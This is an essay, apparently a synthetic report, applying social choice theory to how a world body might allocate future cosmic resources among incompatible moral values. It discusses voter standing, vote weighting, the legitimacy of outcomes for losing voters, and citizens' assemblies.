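# Voting on What the Long-Term Future Is For: Combining Incompatible Moral Values to Allocate Resources

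## The decision to be made and the ideas it needs

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' views into one collective result. French mathematicians began it in the eighteenth century, and economists revived it in the twentieth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists votes, preferences, judgments and levels of welfare among the inputs that the theory's models combine. Most of the standard examples are small, such as an electorate picking a candidate or a jury reaching a verdict. The theory also bears on the much larger decision of what a vast and long-lasting stock of resources should be for when no single outcome can satisfy everyone's moral views.

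This report considers a body with authority to act for the whole world that must decide the purpose of resources that will outlast everyone now alive. Outer space is the most extreme example. The research organisation Forethought argues in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that people will probably settle other star systems if humanity survives, and that in the first periods of settlement they would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be within reach. The body could let whoever arrives first keep what they find, but a handful of owners might then end up with nearly everything. It could give everyone alive an equal share, but much would then go to people who have no use for their share or would use it to do harm. Forethought expects that whatever allocation the body chooses, some moral views will condemn it as a catastrophe.

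People already disagree this deeply about the present. Many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and environmentalists see the destruction of species and ecosystems. Part of the disagreement is hidden in everyday politics because health, wealth and freedom help with almost any goal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, predicts that agreement will break down as these goods become plentiful and people have to decide what to use them for. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about people getting what they want can both support a hospital, but they would build very different things if each had a galaxy.

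A *value system* is a set of moral views about which uses of resources are better or worse. A *criterion* is a standard for judging those uses, such as total welfare or untouched nature. The world body needs a way to decide, given many value systems, which criteria will govern the resources and to what extent.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examined proposals for AI systems that would act on the combined ethical views of society. Baum argues that society has no single combined view until designers make three choices, so these proposals don't let designers avoid taking sides, though they can appear to. The same choices arise in any social choice procedure, with or without AI.

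*Standing* concerns whose values the procedure includes. The candidates include children, future generations and animals, and future people alone could vastly outnumber everyone now living. *Measurement* concerns how to find out what those values are, whether from ballots, surveys, purchases or observed behaviour. *Aggregation* concerns how to combine them.

How values are measured can settle the outcome by itself. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, that is, how much less they value a gain for coming later. The estimated rates ran from minus 6 per cent a year, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which they are worth nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it apparently came from the methods. Even without the extremes, small differences in the rate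 have large effects over long periods. A benefit a thousand years away is worth about one part in 21,000 of the same benefit today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, and about one part in 400 million at 2 per cent.

People also don't always have one true set of values for a better method to find. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving record and her questionnaire answers suggest different sets of values, and there is a case for treating either set as her real values.

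There are also many ways to aggregate votes. An *aggregation rule* is a function that specifies a collective result for every possible combination of ballots. With two voters, two options and no abstentions, there are four possible combinations of ballots. Each can result in a win for either option or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 different rules. Adding a third voter raises the number to 3⁸ = 6,561. These include majority rule, but also the rule that the first voter's choice always wins. An instruction to "combine everyone's values" is therefore not enough to choose a rule without further requirements that eliminate most of the candidates.

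Baum argues that the world body cannot leave these choices to the procedure itself. A procedure can revise its own electorate, but an earlier electorate has to vote on the revision. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Someone must set the initial standing, measurement and aggregation before the first ballot, and whoever does so has already exercised power over the result.

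### Four kinds of incompatibility

Moral views can clash in at least four ways, and a remedy for one kind of clash may be useless for another.

The simplest is rivalry for the same resources. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think that worship matters most but who worship different deities. No act of worship serves both deities, so either of them would find it easier to strike a bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Similar values can therefore be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. Other pairs of views are *resource-compatible*, meaning that the same resources can nearly satisfy both. If one group wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, a society of wise and blissful beings might satisfy both groups.

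Two people can also agree on the facts and on which things matter, but disagree about how to weigh those things against each other. Suppose a future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally gives it a score of +990. Someone who thinks a unit of suffering counts as much as 200 units of happiness gives it −1,000. Similar disputes arise over how much a variety of lives is worth compared with many copies of one excellent life. Other people have no such weights for some pairs of outcomes, because their moral views make those outcomes impossible to compare. If a ballot requires them to score every outcome, those scores will not reflect anything they believe.

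Absolute prohibitions, which psychologists call protected or sacred values, raise a different problem because their holders refuse to trade them at any rate. In Baum's example, one person holds that nobody may ever pollute the environment excessively, while another holds that nobody may ever stop people driving as they like. If a procedure treats each conviction as infinitely strong, the result is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Capping the strength of every conviction avoids this but misrepresents what these two people think. Treating prohibitions as limits on the outcome, instead of weighing them, works well enough until two of them conflict, as they do here.

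Finally, some people see a use of resources as good that others see as bad. To some environmentalists, and to some people whose ethics centres on preventing suffering, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe, whoever did it. The best outcome for them could be a cosmos that remains mostly a permanent nature preserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces would see that preserve as the loss of nearly everything worth having. Unlike Annie, who can ignore Bob's temple, a convinced preservationist cannot ignore a settled galaxy, however far away, because she objects to settlement itself.

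### Linear and diminishing value

How much a division of resources can achieve depends on how much each side needs to have enough. Forethought measures the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. On its scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly reach has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is just as good as a coin toss between those two.

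*Linear value* grows in proportion to the resources used. The usual example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Forethought estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value if the other galaxies were not put to very good use.

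*Diminishing value* grows more slowly as more resources are used, so that its holder is soon nearly satisfied. A simple formula for it is

v(r) = r / (r + k),

where r is the quantity of resources and k is the quantity that brings the holder halfway to full satisfaction. If k is a hundredth of a galaxy, one whole galaxy gives a value of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The other galaxies together can add only the remaining hundredth.

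Two groups with conflicting values may be able to settle easily if one values resources linearly and the other gets diminishing value from them. Forethought describes a majority who want a free, happy and prosperous society on a familiar scale, and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would regard the result as very close to the best possible. This kind of division doesn't work when both views are linear, because each side loses value with every galaxy that goes to the other. If each also has its own specific idea of the best use of resources, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more than it could get from its own share.

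This hopeful case has limits. Linear preferences need not be moral. Someone might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. A view on which extra resources add less and less value may also be hard to satisfy. If goods and bads are valued separately, and the value of the goods levels off, a very small amount of something bad can spoil an otherwise splendid future. In one of Forethought's models, putting one part in 10²² of the resources to bad uses is enough to keep the future from reaching half its potential value.

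The body must also decide what form its result will take. It can choose a single use for everything, or it can adopt a *division*, which gives each use a share. If two voters want different uses, a rule that treats the voters equally and the uses equally, and can pick only one winner, must produce a tie. A division could instead give each use half, for example by splitting up regions of space or periods of time.

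However, equal shares of resources do not satisfy everyone equally. A quarter of the galaxies gives someone whose values scale linearly with resources a quarter of what they hoped for, but it almost fully satisfies someone whose values have quickly diminishing returns. Dividing resources works best when people are competing for them. It does much less for someone who believes that a use is wrong wherever it happens, because they object to giving that use any resources at all.

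### What people want and what they think right

A ballot may express a voter's *tastes* or their *values*. The economist Arrow drew this distinction in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the paper that set out his theorem on the limits of combining rankings. Tastes are a person's ranking of outcomes by what they would consume, while values also include their general standards, such as fairness. Arrow wrote that markets respond only to tastes, but that a theory of social welfare has to start from values.

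Arrow did not think the boundary was sharp, since a neighbour's well-kept lawn gives pleasure much as one's own does. He also did not think the form of a preference was enough to show whether it ought to count. One person may hate the factory smoke that ruins his grounds, while another hates the existence of "heathenism" in a distant country. Arrow thought most people would take the first complaint seriously and dismiss the second as none of that person's business. But that is itself a value judgment, and he suspected that many of his compatriots would reverse it.

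Most votes about the distant future will be about values in Arrow's sense. Someone who votes to leave remote galaxies untouched will never visit one, so the vote is closer to a claim about what is right than to a request for something. This difference affects which voting rule makes sense. If 60 diners want soup and 40 want salad, nobody is mistaken, and the group needs a fair way to share, such as serving both. If 60 engineers think a bridge is safe and 40 think it isn't, one side is wrong, and the group needs a reliable way to find the right answer. Forethought also distinguishes giving everyone what they want from pooling everyone's best guesses, and warns that the two can lead to very different outcomes.

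When ballots are judgments, a well-known argument for majority rule is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose that a question has a correct answer, that each voter has the same chance p of finding it, that p is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, three voters reach the correct answer with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. For 101 voters, the probability is about 0.98. If p is below one half, a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong.

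All of these assumptions are doubtful for moral questions. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers independent of what anyone believes. Even if they do, nobody has a list of known correct answers against which to check voters' competence. Members of one religion or political tradition also learn their views from the same teachers and texts, so a million of their ballots may carry little more information than a few. The theory of judgment aggregation studies the wider problem of how a group can reach consistent collective judgments from the judgments of its members. List (2008) describes this problem in *Judgment aggregation* and finds it in groups as different as families, juries and the UN Security Council.

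Majority voting has other defects when the issue is who gets what. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, considers people who divide a cake by majority vote and care only about their own slices. If there are three of them, two can always replace a proposed division with one that gives them both more at the third's expense, so the voting never settles. Votes also contain no direct information about how much each person stands to gain or lose. Sen concludes that voting is natural for elections, referendums and committee decisions but unsuitable for judging how well a society is doing overall. The world body's decision has features of both, since the body must judge what is right and also hand out shares.

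### A hundred voters and three uses

Suppose that 100 voters rank three possible uses of the resources. Option W would create as many flourishing lives as possible, C would continue human communities and their traditions, and N would leave most places untouched. The voters fall into three groups, and everyone in a group submits the same ranking.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
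|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | W | C | N |
| 35 | C | N | W |
| 25 | N | W | C |

The ballots record only the order in which each voter ranks the options. They don't record how strongly the voter holds a view, how much of the resources would be enough to satisfy it, or whether the voter means it as a wish or as a judgment about what is right.

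## Who has a say, and what makes the result legitimate

The last example started with a fixed group of 100 voters, of whom 40 put W first, 35 put C first and 25 put N first. If the use with the most first choices wins, W wins. Now suppose 40 people whom the rules exclude as too young ask for the vote, and all of them would put C first. If they were admitted, C would win with 75 first choices out of 140.

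When the hundred vote on the request, C's 35 supporters vote in favour. W's 40 supporters vote against, as do N's 25, who prefer W to C, so the request fails by 65 votes to 35. If the 40 applicants could also vote on their own admission, it would pass by 75 to 65. Each result is the majority decision of its electorate, but majority rule cannot settle which electorate should decide. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*.

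One popular remedy is to give a vote to everyone the decision affects, but who is affected depends on what the body decides. If it chooses N, nobody will ever live in most galaxies, whereas nearly everyone who ever lives may live there if it chooses W. The remedy avoids this circularity only by including everyone whom any possible decision would affect, which means every person alive, everyone who might one day exist, and arguably many animals. A stricter version gives a vote only to those the decision will bind. Most of them would still belong to later generations, because the resources will outlast everyone now voting.

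In practice, someone decides beforehand who has a say, on other grounds. Spijkers (2011) recounts in *The United Nations and the Evolution of Global Values* that only states officially at war with the Axis powers were invited to the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945. Italy wanted to join, but the United States refused. American officials told Iceland that it would have to declare war to attend, and its prime minister replied that declaring war so late would be ridiculous. Africa had three delegations, from Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Most of the UN's 193 members joined later, under a charter they did not help write.

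### Candidates for standing

Defining the electorate as all living adults is already a choice, and it may not be a safe one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences", in which case counting everybody could make the result worse. Baum answers that anyone who wants to exclude dangerous people must first define them, and that societies' definitions of madness have changed greatly over the centuries. The risk of abuse is higher when people vote on ultimate values, because each side in the disputes over abortion and religion could propose excluding the other.

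About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Parents can be relied on to defend their children's safety and comfort, but they may not share their children's values. Baum notes, for instance, that younger people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people. Giving parents extra ballots for their children would not fix this, since it would mainly add weight to the values of people with large families. People not yet born have no parents to vote for them, and how to represent them is a separate subject.

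If states have a say instead of individuals, different groups lose representation. A government usually takes one position on behalf of all its citizens, so a value system with 20 per cent support in every country would have over 1.5 billion adherents but might have no delegates. Peoples without a state would also have none.

Animals can suffer from the decision but cannot vote. Some person has to infer what a cow or a frog would want from its behaviour or a brain scan, and the result depends heavily on that person's assumptions. Whether to include animals still matters. Baum imagines robots that run livestock farms and learn their values only from people. They might treat the animals as farms do now, or worse if they learned from managers rather than from farmhands who felt some sympathy. Robots that also learned from the livestock might treat them better, and might even conclude that they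 should free them. Writers have also proposed giving standing to plants, ecosystems and lifeless landscapes. But a barren planet has no behaviour to observe, so its proxy could only vote according to the proxy's own beliefs about barren planets. In a contest between W and N, appointing that proxy would amount to giving N another vote.

Sometimes the choice of who counts in a vote determines who will exist. Baum suggests that present humans might well prefer not to become technologically enhanced "posthumans". If only humans voted, they could then prevent posthumans from ever existing, but giving weight to possible posthumans might change the result.

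The same goes for AI systems. The legal scholar Patrick Hubbard has proposed three tests for giving an AI legal standing: complex interaction with others, self-consciousness, and the ability to pursue the benefit of a group. Baum thinks the tests for a say in a collective choice should, if anything, be less demanding, because a voter doesn't have to function in a courtroom. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead thinks nobody should build machines that would merit standing.

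### Minds that can be copied

Even someone who accepts that an AI system could deserve a vote should reject "one mind, one vote", because software is easy to copy. If a single system doubled its number of copies every day, there would be 2³³ after 33 days, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Whoever had the most computers could win every ballot. Excluding the copies is also morally questionable. Baum compares it to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority kept the vote from a black majority that would have outvoted it.

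Each obvious way to stop AI systems from gaining votes through copying has a drawback. All copies of one original could share a single vote, but copies diverge as their experiences differ, and after a century they might agree on very little. An owner could also start many slightly different originals. The body could cap the combined vote of AI systems at, say, a tenth of the total. That would prevent a takeover, but a million minds would then have the same influence as a trillion, which is hard to reconcile with treating each mind as an equal. Closing the electoral roll on a fixed date would stop the copying but also disenfranchise every child born afterwards. The body could instead count each distinct view once, regardless of how many minds hold it. Copying would then bring no advantage, but a view with ten human supporters would have as much weight as one with a billion.

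### Voting weights in a world body

If the world body counted every person's ballot directly, each person would have the same weight. Existing world bodies seat states instead, so someone must decide how many votes each delegate casts.

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. India, with about 1.47 billion people, has the same vote as Tuvalu, a Pacific island state with about 9,500. States that together have less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Weighting votes by population would instead give India and China over a third of the total, and each country's delegate would cast its votes as a block, including those allotted for millions of citizens who disagreed.

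A third option is to weight votes by financial contribution, as the International Monetary Fund roughly does. Large contributors can threaten to leave, so a body that gives them more votes is more likely to keep its funds. If votes were proportional to current assessed contributions to the UN's regular budget, the United States and China would together have about 42 per cent of them. Using this method to allocate resources that nobody owns yet would carry today's distribution of wealth into the distant future.

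The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that a state's weight should be proportional to the square root of its population. His aim was to give every citizen in the world the same chance of deciding the outcome. Take a country with N voters who face a yes-or-no question, and suppose that each votes as if by tossing a fair coin. One citizen's vote decides the country's position when the other N − 1 voters split evenly. If N − 1 = 2m, the probability of an even split is

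C(2m, m) / 2²ᵐ ≈ 1/√(πm) ≈ √(2/(πN)),

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the 2m voters say yes. With five voters the exact figure is 6/16, or 0.375, and the approximation gives 0.357. A country with four times as many voters leaves each of them with half the chance, not a quarter.

The country's delegate then casts w votes in the world body. If there are many countries and none dominates, the chance that this delegate tips the result is roughly proportional to w. A citizen's overall chance of tipping the result is therefore proportional to w/√N, so citizens of every country have the same chance only if w is proportional to √N.

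If every inhabitant votes, an Indian has about one chance in 48,000 of deciding India's position, and a Tuvaluan has about one in 122 of deciding Tuvalu's, which is about 390 times as high. India has about 155,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. Penrose's weights are proportional to the square root of population, so India's vote counts about 390 times as much as Tuvalu's, which cancels the difference.

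| Weighting rule | India's votes for each vote of Tuvalu's | Whose vote is likelier to decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | A Tuvaluan's, about 390 times |
| Population | about 155,000 | An Indian's, about 390 times |
| Contribution to the UN budget | about 1,000 | An Indian's, about 3 times |
| Square root of population | about 390 | Neither |

Penrose's rule depends on treating each vote as an independent coin toss. If each country instead has a shared leaning, and every level of support from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before the vote, the chance that the other voters in a country of N voters split evenly is 1/N. Weights then have to be proportional to population to give all citizens an equal chance of deciding the outcome. This assumption is closer to the truth on questions of ultimate value, because people in one country often share a religion and a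 schooling. Penrose's rule also suits questions that have a single winner. If the body divides resources in proportion to votes, every ballot moves the shares a little, and the chance of breaking a tie matters much less.

### Reasons for using society's values

Baum found three justifications for consulting everyone in the writing on AI, and all of them also apply to a world body. The *procedural* justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied it to an AI's programmers, who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The *abstention* justification is that designers who would rather not work through ethical questions can leave them to society. The *wise crowd* justification is that combining many people's views gives better results than relying on one person's.

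Abstention doesn't work, because the designers still have to choose who has standing, how to measure their views and how to combine them. The other two justifications conflict. Claiming that a crowd gets better results requires a standard for "better". Using the crowd's own opinion as that standard makes the argument circular, but any other standard relies on the kind of predetermined moral view that the procedural justification was meant to keep out.

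The conflict is a little less sharp than Seth Baum makes it, because Condorcet's jury theorem requires that a correct answer exist, but not that anyone know it beforehand. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) raises two objections to relying on the theorem. First, people often turn to democracy because they are unsure whether moral questions have correct answers, so they can't comfortably assume that such answers exist. Second, the theorem also applies to experts. It takes about 10,000 independent voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time to match 101 experts who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The case for voting therefore rests mostly on the procedural justification.

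The main difficulty with voting is the *democratic imposition problem*, in which the losers live under values they reject, much as they would under a dictator. Some of this imposition is avoidable. *Rational group decision-making* (Prasad, 2019) describes three friends ordering a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would happily eat either, while the third will eat only cheese. Pepperoni would win a majority vote, but all three would consent to cheese. With a galaxy, there may be no option that every voter would accept, since some condemn settling it and others condemn leaving it empty.

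Liberal democracies also limit what a majority can impose. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley points out that American Christians are a majority but cannot make other people go to church. He contrasts this pluralist democracy with a "homogenizing" kind that looks for the true values and applies them to everyone. A world body that picked one purpose for all resources would be homogenizing, even if its elections were fair. A compromise may not avoid this problem. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of people whose values are incompatible.

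Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that pooling people's judgments only moves the moral choices somewhere less visible. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it does well on protecting children and badly on preserving history. Leaving it up does the reverse, and also does well on access to public-domain material. If the system counts the points in favour of each option, leaving it up wins by two to one. If it looks only at the most decisive factor for each option, the two can tie. If any serious objection is enough to rule an option out, neither is permissible. The facts are the same in each case, so the designer decides the outcome by choosing how to combine them. Pooling the opinions of a million people requires the same kind of choice,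 as well as a choice of which people to include.

One could respond by fixing some values in advance. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as the target for AI. They propose minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values beyond those. Similar standards for the world body would rule out some abuses, but W, C and N could all meet them.

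The best procedural defence concedes that no procedure is neutral. A free and equal vote is itself a moral commitment, and someone who thinks that only the faithful or the learned should rule can object to it. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure meant to justify the result needs its own justification. But commitments differ in how much they demand of people who disagree. The philosopher Peter Singer, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, observed that when people insist on different arrangements for a life they share, each in effect claims to be dictator. These claims can't all succeed. An equal say is a compromise in which everyone gives up the claim to decide alone, but nobody has to give up a belief about which use is best. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), adds that majority voting tends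 to leave more people living under rules they have endorsed.

People can dispute the method, then the method for choosing it, and so on without end. Rule by experts has the same problem, since people also disagree about who the experts are, and an equal say at least gives nobody special status. The case for an equal say is strongest where people can't opt out. On Steingrüber and Baum's account, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody who can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop. But nobody can opt out of a decision about all the resources within reach. This defence therefore supports equal votes among those who have standing, though it doesn't settle who they are. It also gives later critics grounds for demanding that the body state its other assumptions openly.

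### What a loser could accept

Suppose W wins outright, and a supporter of N thinks that filling the galaxies with people is gravely wrong. What reason does she have to accept the result? Acceptance can mean several things. For example, she might accept that the body has the right to enforce its decision without agreeing that she has a duty to help carry it out.

She might accept W if she had grounds to think that the procedure produces good outcomes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's test does not require people to understand the authority's reasoning, only to judge its track record. A body that allocates galaxies once has no track record. If the conditions of the jury theorem held, a large majority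 would almost certainly be right, so she ought to change her mind as well as comply. Few dissenters reason like this, and scientists in a minority don't usually conclude from being outnumbered that they are mistaken.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. He thinks a procedure should do better than a lottery and also be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues instead from outcomes that if everyone has a say, one mistaken moral theory is less likely to control everything. The losing voter could find that persuasive before the vote, but once W has taken all the resources, this protection has failed by her standards.

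A citizen's government may have consented on her behalf. That gives the government a reason to keep its word, which matters a lot in practice because states control the means of enforcement, but it gives her less reason to accept the result. The San Francisco conference on the UN Charter shows how little unanimity among states can reveal about their citizens' consent. Four powers presented the draft, amendments needed a two-thirds majority, and in practice the great powers could block any of them. Private organisations and individuals could influence the drafting only from the sidelines. All fifty delegations then approved the charter, but citizens who opposed their own government's position had not consented to it.

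Public reasons would be a more direct way to justify the result to her. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and Jürgen Habermas held that legitimate law must come from real deliberation among free and equal people. W's supporters can't meet Rawls's standard by saying that W creates the most wellbeing, because she doesn't think that extra lives make the universe better. They can say that her side had a full hearing and equal votes, but that is a reason to accept the procedure, not a reason to favour W. A stricter rule that let the body act only on reasons everyone shares would be no fairer, because if the body could not act, the galaxies would stay as they are and N would win by default.

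Her equal say gives her the last and strongest of the four reasons, though a limited one. If she sabotaged the settlement ships, she would be claiming the power to decide for everyone that she denies to W's supporters. She can refrain and still think W wrong, because on this view a group has a right to make some bad decisions about the life its members share, just as a person may make some bad decisions about their own. The reason weakens if her side loses every vote, which is why many constitutions add protections such as vetoes. It weakens further if the wrong she objects to falls on outsiders. Suppose she objects that settlers will take farm animals with them and that billions of the animals will suffer. The animals had no say, and a group's right to make mistakes about its shared life doesn't cover harm to outsiders. The legal theorist Daniel Markovits has argued that civil disobedience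 can be justified as a way of making a democratic procedure more inclusive. She could use that argument to break the law openly in the hope of reopening the question of who counts.

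## Finding the candidate criteria by consultation and deliberation

The supporter of N who lost the vote had an equal say between W, C and N, but no part in choosing them. If the ballot had included a fourth option, such as settling one galaxy in ten and leaving the rest alone, she might have got most of what she wanted. An equal vote does little for people whose views are not on the ballot, so the world body needs a fair way to get from an open question to a short list of criteria.

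### From an open question to a ballot paper

Whoever words the opening question influences the answers. For example, asking "What should people use other galaxies for?" implies that people should use them, while asking "What, if anything, should people do with other galaxies?" leaves room for N.

The organisers then gather statements, and their choice of languages, places and channels decides who sends any in. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, accept almost anything as a statement, from a passage of scripture to a virtual-reality tour of a planned city. They propose a table with a row for each person i and a column for each statement j, where the entry wᵢⱼ is how well the statement matches what the person wants. If mⱼₖ is how well a possible future k fits statement j, then

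Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼₖ

estimates how well that future suits that person. Konya and colleagues leave open how to combine the rows into one decision. Even before that step, the result depends on the columns. A view without a column has no weight, and an idea that appears in ten slightly different columns counts ten times.

Merging duplicates fixes the double counting but gives power to whoever does the merging, usually the organisers' staff or a language model they instruct. Suppose that whichever option gets the most first choices wins, and that of W's 40 supporters, 22 want the flourishing lives to be biological and 18 would prefer them to be digital. If the staff treat these as one option, W wins with 40. If they list them separately, C wins with 35. Someone could split a rival's option on purpose, but even honest staff have no neutral way to choose. One safeguard is to merge two statements only when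 the people who wrote each one accept the new wording.

The next step is to turn slogans into criteria. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both for the good of the community. "Protect life" would cause the same problem here. W's supporters would take it as a reason to spread life to other planets, while N's might take it as a reason to avoid any planet where life could arise by itself.

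A usable criterion specifies what to count. For N, that might be the share of reachable star systems where nothing from Earth ever arrives. The drafters can test the criterion by describing two futures and asking supporters and opponents of N which one scores higher on it. If the answers differ, the wording is still too vague. Greater precision reduces support, because almost everyone is in favour of "flourishing" but each exact definition loses some of them. Drafters who dislike an option could defeat it by defining it narrowly, so its supporters should have the final say on its wording.

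Finally, someone has to cut the list to a length that voters can handle. An expert panel could do it, or the body could set a threshold of support. A threshold looks more neutral, but its level matters a great deal. If a criterion needed 20 per cent support to reach the ballot, a view held by 15 per cent of humanity, or more than 1.2 billion people, would fail.

### What each form of ballot loses

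The organisers also choose how people express their views, both in shortening the list and in the final vote. For example, 35 voters rank C first, N second and W last. One of them thinks human communities matter more than anything else but need very little room.

| Form of ballot | What she might answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | C, then N, then W | Whether the gap between C and N is large or small |
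| Approval (tick every acceptable option) | C and N | Which of the two she prefers, and how strictly she takes "acceptable" |
| Points (share out 100) | C 60, N 30, W 10 | Any common unit, since another voter's 60 points may express a weaker conviction |
| Ideal division of the resources | C 1%, N 90%, W 9% | That C matters most to her |
| Trade-off question | She would give up 1,000 untouched galaxies to save one human community | Her view of every trade-off that the organisers didn't ask about |

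Her ideal division alone would make her look like a supporter of N, but someone who saw only her ranking might give C far more than she thinks it needs. A body that can divide the resources would do better to ask people both to rank the options and to say how much each one needs before more resources add little.

None of these ballots records reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of free speech. A ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not that the first group thinks free speech helps people find the truth or that the second wants to protect people's dignity. Each group could argue with the other's reasons, but a ranking alone makes their dispute look like a difference in taste. A vote based on a passing fad or a neighbour's pressure also looks the same on a ballot as one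 based on a settled conviction.

Written statements keep people's reasons, but they are harder to compare and make it possible to answer in slogans again. Asking more questions doesn't remove the organisers' influence either. As Edelman and colleagues point out, the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so somebody has to pick a few. An interviewer might find out whether a person values integrity by asking about conflicts between honesty and kindness, but would already need some idea of what integrity is to know to ask about them.

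### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Trade-off questions are especially important for W, because "as many flourishing lives as possible" leaves open how much suffering is acceptable. A survey might describe a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and ask how many people would need to live in the utopia to make the world worth creating. Someone who answers 20,000 thinks that 200 utopian lives make up for one life of extreme suffering.

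Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who tended to think that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall. It is much harder to derive an exchange rate from this general tendency.

The ratio of happiness to suffering that people find acceptable may depend on whether a survey asks about creating a world or preserving one that already exists, and on whether they or strangers would bear the suffering. A person may also have no single ratio for a survey to find, because her answer can vary with the kind of suffering. For example, she might refuse a minute of torture in return for years of happiness, yet accept a week of depression in return for a single joyful hour. People also disagree about which happiness counts, since some would include blissful computer programs and others would give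 them no value.

Large numbers are also a problem, because many people have little feeling for the difference between a million and a billion. Others say that no number would be enough. Suppose five people answer 100, 1,000, 20,000, one billion and "no number". The median is 20,000. If the researchers drop the refusal and take the mean of the rest, they get about 250 million. If they treat the refusal as infinity, the mean is infinite. The result therefore depends more on how the researchers average the answers than on almost anything the respondents said.

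Researchers can at least check whether the answers reflect something stable. They could ask the same people thirty versions of the question, varying the kind and amount of suffering, and repeat some weeks later. If the same people keep giving the highest numbers, they probably do weigh suffering more heavily, even if nobody should take their exact figures seriously. Such a survey could show the world body that W's supporters disagree about suffering and need more than one version of the criterion, but it couldn't justify writing "200 to 1" into any of them. Listing several versions would also bring back the danger of splitting W's vote.

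### Citizens' assemblies

Surveys mostly record what people think before they have studied the question. A *citizens' assembly* gives a randomly selected group time to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland used assemblies to break its political deadlock over same-sex marriage and abortion. The Global Assembly, the first with members from around the world, met online from October to December 2021 to discuss how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis.

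To select the Global Assembly's members, a computer first drew 100 points on the map, with the odds weighted by population. According to the external evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, the points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and none in the Pacific islands or Haiti. Local organisations then looked for four to six candidates near each point, producing a pool of 675 people. A second draw took one person from each point so that the group would match the world population in age, gender, education and attitude to climate change.

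The selection was less random than it sounds. Recruiters were supposed to have at least two degrees of separation from their candidates, but the pandemic kept many from knocking on doors, and in some cities approaching strangers was dangerous, so some recruited friends or relatives of acquaintances. A body looking for unpopular moral views would have to worry about this, because people who know a local charity worker may share some of that worker's outlook.

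The members were then briefed with an information booklet and testimony from witnesses, most of whom recorded it on video. A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the booklet. Members did most of their work in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, a notetaker and, where necessary, translators. Editors collected the groups' ideas into a draft, which all the members could revise. The members then voted on the draft clause by clause, and each clause needed a simple majority to pass. The assembly met for 68 hours over 12 weeks, and 98 of the 99 people who started stayed to the end (Global Assembly, 2022).

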